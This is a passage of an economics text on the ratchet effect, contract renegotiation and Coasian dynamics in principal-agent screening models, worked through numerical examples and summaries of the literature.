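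Gerardi and Maestri prove that when both parties are very patient, an employer gains nothing from learning gradually whether a worker's costs are low or high. To learn gradually, she would offer contracts that both types sometimes accept, but with different probabilities, so that each choice told her a little. A worker whose choice makes the employer fairly confident that his costs are low can expect almost no rent afterwards, so she has to pay him a large sum at once. If she also plans a long relationship with high-cost workers, the sum must be so large that a high-cost worker would take it and quit.

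As the parties become more patient, every equilibrium approaches one of two outcomes. If the prior probability that the worker is low-cost is high, the employer offers to cover only low costs, and a high-cost worker quits at once. If that probability is low, she pays just enough to keep a high-cost worker, both types accept in every round, and she never learns which type she has. The threshold is the profit from a known high-cost worker divided by the profit from a known low-cost worker.

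In the running example, the dividing line is 18/32, or 0.5625. With a prior of 1/2, a very patient principal therefore buys 6 units for 24 and earns 18 in every round, compared with 20 under full commitment. If the prior is between 0.5625 and 0.75, she loses the high-cost agent, although under full commitment she would keep him on a smaller order.

These predictions depend on a refusal ending the relationship. Gerardi and Maestri also consider a version in which the employer can make a new offer after a refusal. A known low-cost worker can then hold out for good terms, because both sides expect that once he accepts bad terms, he will never get better ones. The employer can therefore promise him a rent, and some equilibria bring her close to her payoff under full commitment. But many other outcomes are possible, so the theory no longer makes a clear prediction. The prediction also changes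 if the worker's productivity is subject to shocks. *Progressive Learning* (Acharya and Ortner, 2017) shows that such shocks can let the employer learn his type over time.

### When other agents are watching

A single agent can do little except quit to punish a principal who breaks a promise. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2025) studies a principal who deals with a very large number of agents at once. She can still commit to only one round at a time, but she makes promises about later rounds, and all the agents see whether she keeps them. If she cheats one agent, no other agent will reveal that his costs are low. She therefore has a reason to keep paying the agents who have come forward, as long as others have not.

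If revelation is possible at all, the best arrangement has some low-cost agents reveal their costs in every round, and in the long run all of them do. An agent who has just revealed his costs enters a "reward phase", in which he produces more than the efficient quantity and the principal pays him as if his costs were high. After a limited number of rounds he enters an "exploitation phase", in which he produces the efficient quantity and the principal pays only his actual costs. The principal pays agents who have not revealed low costs enough to cover high costs, but orders less from them than the efficient quantity for a high-cost agent. That quantity grows as low-cost agents leave the pool.

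The principal would rather pay the low-cost agent's whole rent at once, because she would then have no promise of later payment to break. But a high-cost agent would take a large single payment and leave. To prevent this, she pays no more in any round than a high-cost agent's cost of producing that round's order, and spreads the rent over several rounds. Larger orders raise this limit, so she orders more than the efficient quantity to pay more of the rent early.

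For very patient parties, Ekmekci and colleagues derive an exact condition for revelation. Applied to the running example, with Q as the order in the reward phase, it is

32 − 18 > ln(Q/(Q − 6)) × (32 − 6Q + Q²/2)

for some Q of 8 or more. The left side is the principal's gain per round from learning that an agent is low-cost. The expression in brackets is what she gives up per round by rewarding an agent instead of exploiting him, and the logarithm measures how long the reward phase lasts, allowing for discounting. The left side is 14, and the right side is at least 20 for every Q. So even with a large audience, the low-cost agents in the example never reveal themselves.

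A wider difference in costs makes revelation easier. In Ekmekci and colleagues' numerical example, the principal values q units at 2√q and the high cost is 3. Low-cost agents reveal their type if their cost is 1.5 or 2, but not if it is 2.5, because a small cost difference reduces the value of the information more than it reduces the rent.

The number of agents also matters. In a fixed, finite group, some agent must be the last to reveal his type. The principal would then have nothing more to learn, so she would break her promise to him. Because he knows this, he does not reveal his type. That makes the previous agent the last, and by the same reasoning no agent reveals his type. Turnover can prevent this, because new agents keep bringing new information.

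Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that some careers follow the pattern they predict, in which pay rises greatly once an employer discovers a worker's ability and declines later. One of their examples is the pay cut that the cast of *The Simpsons* accepted in 2011, but this is weak evidence for the model because the cast agreed to the cut to keep the show on the air. Ekmekci and colleagues also warn that rising productivity could hide the decline.

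### When neither side knows how hard the job is

An agent can gain by misleading the principal even if he starts with no private information. When a firm installs new machinery, the firm and its workers may both be unsure how difficult the new job is. In Bhaskar's model, both sides learn about the difficulty from output, but only the worker knows how hard he tried.

Suppose that a worker who makes an effort succeeds 80% of the time at an easy job and 50% of the time at a hard one. If he shirks, he succeeds 50% and 20% of the time. He and the principal initially think the job is equally likely to be easy or hard, and she expects him to make an effort. If he fails, she lowers her estimate of the probability that the job is easy to 0.29. If he secretly shirked, he knows that shirking made failure more likely, so his estimate falls only to 0.38. If he shirks and succeeds, her estimate rises to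 0.62 and his to 0.71. In both cases he thinks the job is more likely to be easy than she does, so he expects her next contract to pay him more than he needs.

To deter shirking, the principal has to make pay depend more strongly on output, but Bhaskar shows that the worker then gains in the short run by working harder than she intended. She may conclude that the job is easier than it is and offer him terms that are too harsh, but he can quit at no loss. His expected future payoff therefore rises if he works slightly less than she intended, but does not fall if he works slightly more. As a result, no payment scheme can get him to choose any particular level of effort strictly between the minimum and the maximum. The same asymmetry prevents full separation in Laffont and Tirole's model.

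The difficulty disappears if a long-term contract binds both sides, or if the worker's outside opportunities are uncertain enough that a tiny change in terms does not determine whether he quits. *The ratchet effect* (Bhaskar and Roketskiy, 2023) also gives conditions under which the principal can get the worker to randomise over effort levels.

*The Curse of Long Horizons* (Bhaskar and Mailath, 2018) shows that the problem can get worse in a long relationship, even though both sides learn how hard the job is. In the model, a risk-averse worker chooses between working and shirking. The principal needs strong incentives to prevent shirking in later rounds, and these are worth more to a worker who knows that the job is easier than she thinks. This raises what he can gain by misleading her now, so she must offer even stronger incentives in the earlier rounds and pay him for the extra risk. Under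 a condition that always holds when there are only two possible results, the worker's gain from shirking grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds left. Inducing effort in every round is therefore never best for the principal in a very long relationship.

The analysis so far assumes that the worker's outside options do not improve much when he does well. If other employers see his results and bid for him, he has a reason to look as able as possible. Bhaskar and Mailath find that concern for the future makes him work harder if his outside option responds strongly enough to what the public believes about him. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* reports laboratory results that point the same way, with labor-market competition nearly eliminating the ratchet effect.

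*On the Ratchet Effect with Product Market Competition* (Bisceglia and Piccolo, 2025) studies firms that compete for customers and whose owners use one-round contracts with managers who privately know their costs. Some owners learn their manager's type early, but the industry's total output does not necessarily rise afterwards.

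## Renegotiating a long-term contract by mutual consent

A long-term contract protects the rent of an agent who reveals that his costs are low, even if the parties can renegotiate it. But once the principal knows that an agent has high costs, both of them could gain by agreeing to a larger order. A low-cost agent who expects that larger order has more reason to pose as high-cost.

The standard model has five steps:

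1. The principal offers a contract that sets quantities and payments for both rounds. The agent, who already knows his cost, accepts or refuses.
2. The agent picks one of the options in the contract, delivers the first-round quantity and collects his payment.
3. The principal updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. She may offer new terms for the second round, either a single contract or a menu.
5. The agent accepts or refuses. If he refuses, the second-round terms of the original contract apply.

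### A change that harms nobody at the time

Suppose the parties sign the contract that is best under full commitment, which lets the agent choose either 8 units for 24 in each round or 4 units for 16 in each round. The agent picks the smaller order, and the principal concludes that his costs are high. She now knows that a fifth and a sixth unit would be worth more to her than they would cost him, so she proposes to replace "4 units for 16" with "6 units for 24" in the second round. The agent earns zero either way, and her payoff from the round rises from 16 to 18.

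The principal has no similar offer to make to an agent who picked the larger order. He already produces the efficient quantity, so she could change only the payment, and that would leave one of them worse off.

A low-cost agent can foresee the new offer. If he poses as high-cost, he earns 8 in the first round and 12 in the second, for a total of 20, compared with 16 if he is honest. To keep him honest, the principal has to promise him 20. She can do this with a contract that lets the agent choose between 8 units for 26 in each round and 4 units for 16 followed by 6 units for 24. She then earns 44 from a low-cost agent and 34 from a high-cost one, an average of 39.

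The contract spreads the low-cost agent's rent over both rounds, so a high-cost agent cannot profit by taking the larger order in the first round and then leaving. He would lose 6 in each round on that order. The principal therefore doesn't need to push the two first-round orders further apart, and she does slightly better than the 38.5 she gets when the types separate under short-term contracts.

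The principal does much worse if she signs the full-commitment contract and leaves renegotiation open. If some low-cost agents chose honestly, she would raise the second-round order above 4 after seeing the high-cost choice, and low-cost agents would earn more by hiding their type. So every low-cost agent hides. She then learns nothing from the first round and offers the one-round menu in the second.

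| Arrangement | Orders from the high-cost type | Principal's payoff | Rent of the low-cost type | Expected total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 4, then 4 | 40 | 16 | 48 |
| Larger second order written in from the start | 4, then 6 | 39 | 20 | 49 |
| Full-commitment contract signed, renegotiation possible | 4, then 4 | 36 | 16 | 44 |

In the last row, a high-cost agent never gets his larger order, but the possibility that he could get it costs the principal 4. The low-cost agents deliver 4 units in the first round when they could have delivered 8.

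In the middle row, the larger order adds 1 to the expected surplus but 2 to the expected rent, so the principal is worse off even though the total surplus is higher.

### Why the principal cannot gain from it

Renegotiation cannot raise the principal's payoff above the 40 she earns under full commitment, because a complete contract, which sets terms for every case that matters, could have included any renegotiated terms from the start. Renegotiation can lower her payoff, because the contract that is best at signing may not stay best later.

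Dewatripont and Maskin trace the difficulty to objectives that change over time. In the example, the small order for the high-cost type is there only to deter imitation, so it serves no purpose once the agent has chosen. Their other case involves decisions that nobody can undo. A teacher announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would be happier without the test. But if the pupils expect her to cancel it, they will not study.

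The same thing can happen when the agent's effort is hidden. Suppose a risk-averse agent's pay depends on his output, so he has a reason to work hard. After he has worked, but before anyone knows the output, the principal can offer him a fixed sum slightly below his expected pay. He accepts because it frees him from the risk. But if he expects this offer, he has no reason to work hard. Dewatripont and Maskin explain that if the principal wants more than minimal effort, the best contract that survives renegotiation has the agent randomise his effort. His past effort is then a hidden type: the principal doesn't know how hard he worked, so she can't calculate a sum that would insure him fully.

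The renegotiation-proofness principle simplifies the search for the best contract. It holds that the principal loses nothing by considering only renegotiation-proof contracts, meaning those that no later offer can replace to the benefit of both sides. Suppose the parties sign contract A, and everyone expects the principal to replace its second-round terms with B. She could instead write B into the contract at the start. The agent would end up with the same terms, so he would make the same first-round choice, and she would draw the same conclusion about his type. She would also have no reason to replace B later. If she preferred another offer that the agent would accept in place of B, he would also have accepted it in place of A, so she would have offered it instead of B. Laffont and Martimort credit the proofs to Dewatripont (1986) and Hart and Tirole (1988).

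Taken literally, the principle implies that the parties never rewrite a well-designed contract, even though the possibility of rewriting it determines its terms. The middle row of the table shows such a contract.

### Slower revelation of types

Writing in the larger order is one way to make a contract renegotiation-proof. The alternative is to prevent the principal from learning the agent's type in the first round. *Renegotiation and Information Revelation Over Time* (Dewatripont 1989) examines this choice in labor contracts where the firm has private information about its profitability and employment can change between periods. The best contract repeats the one-period terms throughout if the parties can commit. Without commitment, both sides could gain from changing the contract once it reveals information, so they have to consider how quickly that information should come out.

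Dewatripont and Maskin show the trade-off in a small model. A risk-averse firm buys insurance before it learns whether business will be good or bad. The insurer, who is the principal, sees only how many workers the firm employs at each of two dates. A firm with good business would like to claim the payment meant for bad times. To discourage this, the contract requires a firm that claims bad times to employ fewer workers than would be efficient, which reduces profit more when business is good than when it is bad. If the insurer learns from employment at the first date that business is bad, both sides would then prefer efficient employment at the second.

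If the firm does not randomise, a contract can be renegotiation-proof in only two ways. Either the firm employs the same number of workers in good and bad times at the first date, or the contract sets efficient employment for bad times at the second. Randomising allows an intermediate case, in which a firm with good business sometimes acts at the first date as if business were bad, so the insurer remains unsure. If she then offered to raise employment, she would also have to pay more to a firm that had been hiding good business. The contract is renegotiation-proof if firms hide good business often enough for this extra payment to cancel out the efficiency gain.

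If there is some pooling, the insurer may not learn the truth until the second date, whereas under full commitment she would learn it at the first. Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that renegotiation tends to slow the revelation of private information. They also find that some pooling is worthwhile if second-period employment is large enough relative to first-period employment. Similarly, in Laffont and Tirole's work on procurement, first-round pooling becomes desirable when the second round is long enough. In their 1990 paper, they fully characterise the equilibrium of the two-round procurement model, with randomised choices and without restricting the quantities.

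### How many low-cost agents should hide

The running example is simple enough to solve completely. Let the second round count d times as much as the first. For example, d = 4 could represent a second round that lasts four times as long, with no further chance to renegotiate. Suppose a low-cost agent takes the high-cost option with probability x, and a high-cost agent always takes it.

After seeing that choice, the principal holds odds of x to 1 that the agent is low-cost. By the one-round rule, the second-round order she then wants from the high-cost type is

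q = 6 − 2x.

When the principal signs the contract, she would like this order to be 4. But the agent knows she would later raise any order below 6 − 2x, so she sets it at exactly 6 − 2x. She could credibly promise a larger order, up to 6, because a low-cost agent would refuse any later cut that reduced his rent, but she has no reason to.

In the second round, all low-cost agents deliver 8 units, including those who hid, because the terms offered after the high-cost choice include an 8-unit option with the same rent. The principal's payoff per unit of weight is ½(32 + 4q − q²/2), which equals 19 + x(2 − x). This rises from 19 when no low-cost agents hide to 20 when they all do.

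The cost of hiding falls in the first round, when the hidden low-cost agents deliver the high-cost order. If that order is q, the principal's first-round payoff is

½[32(1 − x) + x(8q − q²/2) + 4q − q²/2].

The best first-round order is (4 + 8x)/(1 + x), which rises from 4 to 6 as more low-cost agents hide. The payoff is then 20 − 4x/(1 + x). Compared with full separation, hiding therefore gains the principal

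d·x(2 − x) − 4x/(1 + x).

This is positive only if d exceeds 4/[(1 + x)(2 − x)]. The denominator is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 9/4, so pooling is worthwhile only if d is above 16/9, or about 1.78. At that threshold, the best x jumps from 0 to 1/2.

The jump occurs because the first few agents to hide reduce surplus the most. When hardly anyone hides, the principal sets the first-round order at about 4 to suit the high-cost type. A low-cost agent who delivers 4 units instead of 8 produces 8 less in surplus. When many hide, she raises the common order towards 6, and each hidden agent then produces only about 2 less. For values of d just above 16/9, she would lose money if a few low-cost agents hid but gain a little if half of them did.

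| Weight of the second round (d) | Share of low-cost agents who hide (x) | First-round order from the high-cost type | Second-round order from the high-cost type | Principal's payoff | Shortfall from full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 39 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 5.53 | 4.76 | 58.18 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 5.84 | 4.29 | 98.07 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 5.95 | 4.11 | 218.03 | 1.97 |

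When the second round matters more, the principal gives up more in the first round to protect the second. When the two rounds matter equally, she learns every agent's type in the first round. At d = 4, only about 15% of low-cost agents reveal their type in that round.

The principal's loss from being unable to commit never exceeds 2, however long the second round is. She can always order 6 units for 24 from everyone in the first round, which earns her 18 instead of the 20 she would earn from the one-round menu, and then use that menu in the second. But she can always do better than complete pooling by letting a few low-cost agents reveal themselves in the first round, because they then deliver 8 units instead of 6. This slightly raises the second-round order for high-cost agents, which is 4 under complete pooling. Since 4 is her preferred order in that case, the small increase barely reduces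 her profit.

Laffont and Martimort compare only complete separation with complete pooling. In the example, their formula puts the threshold between the two at d = 2, where each earns the principal 58. Partial pooling earns her 58.18, so randomising slightly improves on both and lowers the threshold a little. For large d, complete pooling very closely approximates the best contract.

Nobody has to tell the low-cost agents to randomise, because their incentives keep the share who hide from falling below the share the contract was designed for. Suppose the contract is designed for half of them to hide (x = 1/2), with a second-round order of 5. If fewer than half hid, the principal would be more confident that she faced a high-cost agent and would raise the order. Hiding would then pay better than honesty, so more agents would hide. If more than half hid, she would want a smaller order, but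 the agents who hid would hold her to the original terms. Hiding and honesty would pay the same, so the contract is consistent with any share from a half upwards. Theorists usually select the equilibrium that is best for the principal, in which exactly half hide. She can come very close to it by adding a tiny bonus to the low-cost option.

### Who gains and who loses

In the example, first-round surplus is 24 however many low-cost agents hide, because the larger order from high-cost agents exactly offsets the smaller deliveries of the low-cost agents who hide. Second-round surplus is 25 − x² per unit of weight, compared with 24 under full commitment. The best renegotiation-proof contract therefore raises total surplus by d(1 − x²). With d = 2, total surplus rises from 72 to about 73.2. The low-cost agent's rent rises from 24 to about 30.1, the principal's payoff falls from 60 to 58.18, and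 the high-cost agent still earns nothing.

A regulator who cared only about total surplus would thus prefer to let the parties renegotiate, even though the principal would pay to prevent it. However, this ranking comes from this example, and the loss need not fall on the principal. In Dewatripont and Maskin's insurance model, competition holds insurers to zero expected profit, so the firm, which is the agent, bears the whole loss from being unable to commit and gets worse insurance.

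The party who writes the contract may also have a goal other than maximising the principal's payoff. Evans and Reiche study a planner who designs the terms on which two other people trade, such as a company's headquarters setting a price schedule for one of its divisions. The division sells to a customer, and only he knows how much he is willing to pay. Headquarters may want him to buy more than would maximise the division's profit, because his purchases affect what other divisions can sell him later. After he places an order, the division can offer him a different deal, but he can insist on the original one.

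Evans and Reiche work out which purchasing patterns headquarters can still achieve. Customers with a higher willingness to pay must buy more, as they would under full commitment, and those with the highest must buy the efficient quantity. Everyone else must buy at most the efficient quantity and at least what they would have bought if the division had designed the terms itself. Purchases also must not rise too steeply with willingness to pay, and the limit depends on how common each type of customer is.

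In a single round of the running example, the corresponding range for the high-cost type is 4 to 6 units. A planner who wants 5 can offer a menu of 8 units for 26 or 5 units for 20. Half of the low-cost agents claim to be high-cost, so the principal assigns a probability of 1/3 to the low-cost type when an agent makes that claim. At that probability, the planner's menu is also the best one for her, so she offers it again, and the low-cost agents who claimed to be high-cost choose the 8 units. A planner who wanted 3 units would fail, because the principal would raise the order even if every low-cost agent had claimed to be high-cost.

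Evans and Reiche prove that every equilibrium has the same final outcome. The planner can write the menu without knowing the prior, although the prior determines which menus survive renegotiation.

### When the agent makes the new offer

In the analysis so far, the agent cannot propose changes to the contract. This keeps the analysis simple, because an offer from the principal reveals nothing that the agent doesn't already know. An offer from the agent may reveal his type, so the principal has to decide what to infer from it.

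The full-commitment contract would be even more fragile if the agent made the offers. Once the principal believed that he was high-cost, he could ask for 26 for 6 units. She would earn 16, the same as from the original 4 units for 16, and he would keep the whole gain of 2. A low-cost agent who hid his type would earn 8 and then 14, a total of 22, compared with the 20 he could get when the principal makes the offers. But a contract that already specifies 6 units for 24 leaves no surplus to share, whoever makes the offer.

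With partial pooling, the principal must consider which types of agent would make a given proposal. In the contract designed for x = 1/2, the second-round options after the high-cost choice are 5 units for 20 and 8 units for 26. Suppose an agent now asks to deliver 6 units for 24. If he is high-cost, accepting would raise her payoff from 17.5 to 18. But a low-cost agent who made the high-cost choice would also want this deal, since it would raise his rent from 10 to 12, and accepting it from him would lower her payoff from 22 to 18. If she thinks both types would make the request, she puts the odds at two to one that the agent is high-cost, and she should refuse.

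She might instead accept, believing that only high-cost agents would ask. Dewatripont and Maskin report that Maskin and Tirole ruled out this kind of instability for two periods with a single proposal, by showing that the contract that is best when the uninformed party makes the offer is also "strongly" renegotiation-proof when the informed party makes it. The original terms are then the only equilibrium outcome of the renegotiation. The result does not extend to three or more periods, where contracts with this property may not exist.

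Poitevin and Beaudry (1993), in *Signalling and Renegotiation in Contractual Relationships*, study a signalling game, in which the informed party moves first, and allow unlimited rounds of renegotiation before anyone carries out the contract. In the one-round version, theorists usually favor the outcome in which the informed party proves its type by accepting some inefficiency that the other type would not accept. Once it has done so, both sides would want to remove the inefficiency. Poitevin and Beaudry find that the outcome favored in the one-round game is never an equilibrium when renegotiation is unlimited.

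Even with no limit on renegotiation, the contract that the parties finally carry out can still be inefficient. The informed types can pool at first and separate in later rounds, so the final terms depend on what the uninformed party initially believed.

### When renegotiation may fail

The parties may not get the chance to change their contract. They may run out of time before the second delivery, or the person who can approve new terms may be away. Suppose they can renegotiate only with probability λ, and no court can verify whether they had the chance.

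In the running example with equal rounds, the principal does best by leaving "4 units for 16" in the contract for both rounds. If she gets the chance to renegotiate, which happens with probability λ, she raises the second-round order to 6. A low-cost agent who hid his type would get the larger order only in that case, so a rent of 16 + 4λ is enough to make him reveal it. The principal earns 40 − λ and total surplus is 48 + λ. Pooling is now worthwhile only if λd exceeds 16/9, so lowering λ has the same effect on pooling as shortening the second round.

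Here the parties actually rewrite their contract when they can. The renegotiation-proofness principle no longer applies, because the contract would have to specify 6 units if the parties could meet and 4 if they could not, and a court could not enforce that. So the fact that parties revise a contract does not show that they designed it badly.

Sun (2026), in *The Screening Cost of Liquidity*, also gives renegotiation a probability of success, but uses the term differently. A principal with cheap funds pays a supplier partly in advance and partly after a verifiable signal of quality. The advance saves the supplier from borrowing at high rates but is worth the same to every type. The later payment can separate the types because it is worth more to a better supplier, who is more likely to produce a good signal. With probability λ the principal "renegotiates" and pays nothing after the signal.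 The supplier gets nothing in return, so this is closer to a breach than a change by mutual consent.

The supplier therefore values the later payment at only 1 − λ of its face value, and Sun finds that the payment's power to separate types shrinks in the same proportion. Sun concludes that the best contract shifts towards the advance as λ rises and becomes a pure advance at λ = 1. For intermediate values of λ, this shift seems to require some further limit on what the principal can promise. Both parties are risk-neutral and the model puts no ceiling on the later payment, so a principal who pays only half the time could promise twice as much. At λ = 1 no further limit is needed, because a supplier who knows that the principal will never pay places no value on any promise.

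## Renegotiation over many rounds

With two rounds, the parties can renegotiate only once. With more, the principal can revise her offer after each choice the agent makes, and each refusal makes her more confident that she faces the less profitable type. Hart and Tirole analyse this case in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, using a model in which the agent either gets a good or does not each round.

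A seller, the principal, owns a durable good that costs her nothing to supply. She can rent it to the same buyer, the agent, in every round. Having it for one round is worth either 3 or 1 to him, with equal probability, and his value never changes. Like the low-cost type in the running example, the high-value buyer can pass for the other type and so earns an information rent.

In a single round, a rent of 3 attracts only the high-value buyer and earns the seller 1.5 on average, while a rent of 1 attracts both and earns her 1. She prefers the high rent whenever the probability of a high-value buyer exceeds the ratio of the low value to the high value, here one third. Following Hart and Tirole, *Screening by mode of trade* (Beccuti and Möller, 2021) calls a seller "soft" if her prior is below this ratio and "tough" if it is above, as it is in this example.

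### Two rounds without discounting

Under full commitment, the seller charges 3 in each of the two rounds and earns an expected total of 3. The low-value buyer never gets the good.

If the parties can renegotiate, the seller cannot keep to this plan. Once a buyer has turned down a rent of 3, she concludes that he is a low-value buyer and offers him the second round for 1. A high-value buyer can gain 2 by waiting for that offer. To get him to sign at the start, she has to leave him the same gain, so she charges him 4 for both rounds, which are worth 6 to him. The low-value buyer does not rent in the first round and pays 1 for the second. The seller earns 4 from a high-value buyer and 1 from a low-value buyer, an average of 2.5. She can write these terms into the original contract.

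She could instead sell everyone the good for both rounds at a price of 2, which earns her 2. Her other option is to charge 6 for both rounds and have half of the high-value buyers refuse. After a refusal, the probability of a high-value buyer would be exactly one third, so she would be willing to charge 3 in the second round, and a high-value buyer would gain nothing by waiting. A quarter of all buyers would then pay 6 and another quarter would pay 3, for an average of 2.25. The general formulas in the lecture notes *DG monopoly with Fixed Types* imply that, with values of 3 and 1, this slower approach is her best option only if the prior is above 5/9.

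### Why a renegotiable rental works like a sale

These are also the prices and profits of a seller who sells the good outright but cannot commit to future prices. In 1972, Ronald Coase pointed out that such a seller competes with herself. After selling to the buyers who value the good most, she wants to cut the price for the rest, and buyers who expect the cut wait for it. Economists call this pattern of falling prices and waiting buyers Coasian dynamics.

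A buyer who owns the good can use it in every later round, whatever the seller learns about him. A buyer with a long-term rental contract has the same security, because he can refuse any change. He already gets the good in every round, so no change could benefit both sides. A buyer who has not signed a rental contract is in the same position as one who has not bought the good. In either case, the seller will offer him the good for 1 if her posterior is below one third and for 3 if it is above.

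Short-term rental contracts remove this security and bring back the ratchet effect. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* therefore ranks her profit highest under full commitment, lower under renegotiation and lowest under short-term rental. In the two-round example, though, renegotiation and short-term rental are equally profitable. With short-term rental, she can rent to everyone for 1 in the first round, learn nothing, and charge 3 in the second, which again earns her 2.5.

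### Three rounds

Short-term rental becomes less profitable than renegotiation when there are three rounds and the parties discount the future. Let d be the discount factor, and suppose that the seller wants to separate the buyers in the first round. A buyer who refuses her offer then looks like a low-value buyer and pays 1 in each later round. A high-value buyer who refuses therefore gains 2 in the second round and 2 in the third, worth 2(d + d²) when he makes his choice. If he accepts, the seller knows his value and charges him 3 from then on, so his only gain is in the first round. He accepts a first-round rent of R only if

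3 − R ≥ 2(d + d²).

If d + d² is greater than 1, which happens when d is above about 0.62, R has to be below 1. A low-value buyer then accepts too and leaves afterwards, like the high-cost agent who takes the money and runs, so the seller cannot separate the buyers. The threshold for d is the same whatever the buyers' two values are.

Some high-value buyers could still reveal themselves in the first round, as long as enough others refuse the offer that the seller's posterior stays at one third or above. *DG monopoly with Fixed Types* compares this with renting to everyone first and separating the buyers over the last two rounds. Waiting is better when d = 0.8. The seller charges everyone 1 in the first round. In the second, she asks 1.4, which only the high-value buyer accepts, and in the third she charges him 3 and the low-value buyer 1.

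With a long-term contract, she can separate the buyers at once, because she can promise the high-value buyer good terms for all three rounds. The table gives values at the start of the first round, with d = 0.8.

| Arrangement | When the low-value buyer gets the good | Seller's payoff | Rent of the high-value buyer | Expected total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | Never | 3.66 | 0 | 3.66 |
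| Long-term contract, renegotiation possible | Rounds 2 and 3 | 2.94 | 2.88 | 4.38 |
| Short-term rental | Rounds 1 and 3 | 2.84 | 3.28 | 4.48 |

The high-value buyer gets the good in every round under all three arrangements, so total surplus depends on when the low-value buyer gets it. The ranking by total surplus is the reverse of the seller's ranking.

The seller earns 0.5 more by separating the buyers than by renting to everyone for 1. With a long-term contract she gets this gain in the first round, but with short-term rental she has to wait until the second-to-last. Over T rounds, waiting costs her 0.5(1 − d^(T−2)), which is 0.1 for three rounds and approaches 0.5 as T grows.

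This ranking, with renting worst, requires the seller to recognise the buyer from one round to the next. If buyers are anonymous, renting is best for the seller, because renting today has no effect on the rent a buyer pays tomorrow. She can charge 3 in every round and earn as much as under full commitment. Anonymity doesn't help a seller who sells outright, since buyers leave the market once they have bought and she still wants to cut the price for those who remain.

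The model also assumes that both sides are equally patient and will certainly be able to trade again. Beccuti and Möller change both assumptions for a soft seller. Their seller is more patient than the buyer, and something may prevent trade in the second round. With a long-term contract, she would supply everyone in both rounds and collect the money in the second. With only short-term contracts, she can sell the good or rent it out. A sale secures the good for both rounds, but she has to collect all the money in the first. A rental postpones part of the payment but may be cut short. Beccuti and Möller find that she may do best to sell to high-value buyers and rent to low-value ones, even if high-value buyers are rare. A high-value buyer who buys gives up the information rent he could have earned in the second round, which is a form of deferred payment to the seller.

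### How beliefs fall and terms soften

When high-value buyers are common, the seller lowers the rent she offers in several steps. Suppose the prior probability of a high-value buyer is 0.8, the discount factor is 0.9, and the relationship can continue indefinitely. In each round, the seller offers permanent use of the good, at a fixed rent per round, to a buyer who has not yet signed a contract.

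| Round | Probability of high value before the offer | Rent per round | Share of all buyers who sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.54 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.38 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 10% |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 20% |

We can work out the rents backwards from the last round. A high-value buyer who waits for the rent of 1 gains 2 per round, but starts one round later. He is equally willing to sign in the third round if he gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 per round, so the rent is 1.2. To sign in the second round, he must gain 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 per round, and to sign in the first, 0.9 × 1.62, or about 1.46.

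High-value buyers are indifferent about when they sign, so the equilibrium determines how many sign in each round. Enough must sign to lower the seller's posterior to the level at which she is just willing to make the next offer. Another round of screening earns her more from the high-value buyers who have not signed, but it delays her income from everyone else. As the posterior falls, the extra income shrinks, and below one third it no longer covers the cost of delay. She then offers the good for 1, and both types have it in every later round.

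The seller's discounted average earnings are about 1.27 per round, compared with 2.4 under full commitment. If the discount factor is 0.99, she still makes four offers, but starts at a rent of only 1.06 and earns about 1.03. A patient buyer loses very little by waiting one more round, so the seller cannot charge much extra for signing early. The Coase conjecture describes the limit of this process, where the seller can revise her offer very frequently and sells to everyone almost at once at a price close to the lowest buyer value. These figures assume that she posts prices and cannot ration the good to learn less from a refusal.

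### When the size of the order can vary

In the rental model, the seller can only delay trade with the low-value buyer. In the running example, the principal can also order less than the efficient quantity from a high-cost agent. *Dynamic contracting under adverse selection and renegotiation* (Maestri, 2017) analyses a seller who can vary what each buyer gets, with long-term contracts and infinitely many rounds. The seller again screens out the high-value buyers one group after another. Maestri finds that as the parties become more patient, the seller gains less and less rent by distorting what the low-value buyers get. In the limit, all distortions disappear and every buyer gets the efficient amount.

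Strulovici (2016), in *Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture*, reaches a similar result for parties who can keep revising a single contract before they carry it out. In each round, the principal proposes a menu, and the agent either picks a contract from it or keeps the one he has. With probability η, the talks then break down and the parties carry out the contract in force. If η is 1, the principal can make only one offer, and she gets her full-commitment payoff. Strulovici proves that as η approaches zero, all perfect Bayesian equilibria approach the same outcome, in which the types separate and each trades the efficient quantity.

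In a single round of the running example, the high-cost agent produces 6 units for 24 and the low-cost agent produces 8 units for 28. The low-cost agent earns 12, the same as he would earn from the high-cost agent's contract. The principal gains 18 from the high-cost agent and 20 from the low-cost one, an average of 19, compared with 20 under full commitment.

The two contracts don't depend on the prior, but the principal's loss does. If the probability of the low-cost type were 0.7, she would order only about 1.3 units from the high-cost type under full commitment and earn 22.7. With unlimited renegotiation, she would still end up with orders of 6 and 8 and earn 19.4.

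The principal gives in because she can offer the two efficient contracts at any time and end the screening. She benefits from holding out for a lower rent only if the expected saving exceeds what she would lose if the talks broke off with an inefficient contract in force. However, a very small distortion is nearly always worth keeping because it saves more in rent than it loses in surplus, as in the one-round menu. In Strulovici's model, the order therefore approaches the efficient quantity but never reaches it in a finite number of rounds, whereas the seller in the rental example finished in four. Most of his proof concerns the speed of this process, and he shows that if interruptions are rare enough, the contract is very likely to be almost efficient by the time one occurs.

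### The share the principal keeps

In the rental model, the efficient quantity is one unit per round for both types. A patient seller therefore eventually charges everyone 1, and earns no more from a high-value buyer than from a low-value one. In the running example, the efficient quantities differ. The seventh and eighth units from a low-cost agent add 2 to the surplus, and the principal keeps all of it by paying him only their cost. Strulovici concludes that the efficiency part of the Coase conjecture carries over to contracts with variable quantities, but that the principal always keeps some of the gains from dealing with the more efficient type. As the two efficient quantities converge, this share shrinks to zero and the original conjecture holds in the limit.

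Strulovici also finds that when quantities can vary, the seller's profit changes smoothly between the "gap" case, in which even the lowest value exceeds her cost, and the "no-gap" case, in which it does not. In the original rental model, her profit jumps between the two. A very patient seller's profit falls towards zero as the low value falls towards her cost of zero. But if the low value is exactly zero, she gains nothing by cutting the rent to reach that buyer, so she can charge the high-value buyer 3 and earn 1.5 per round.

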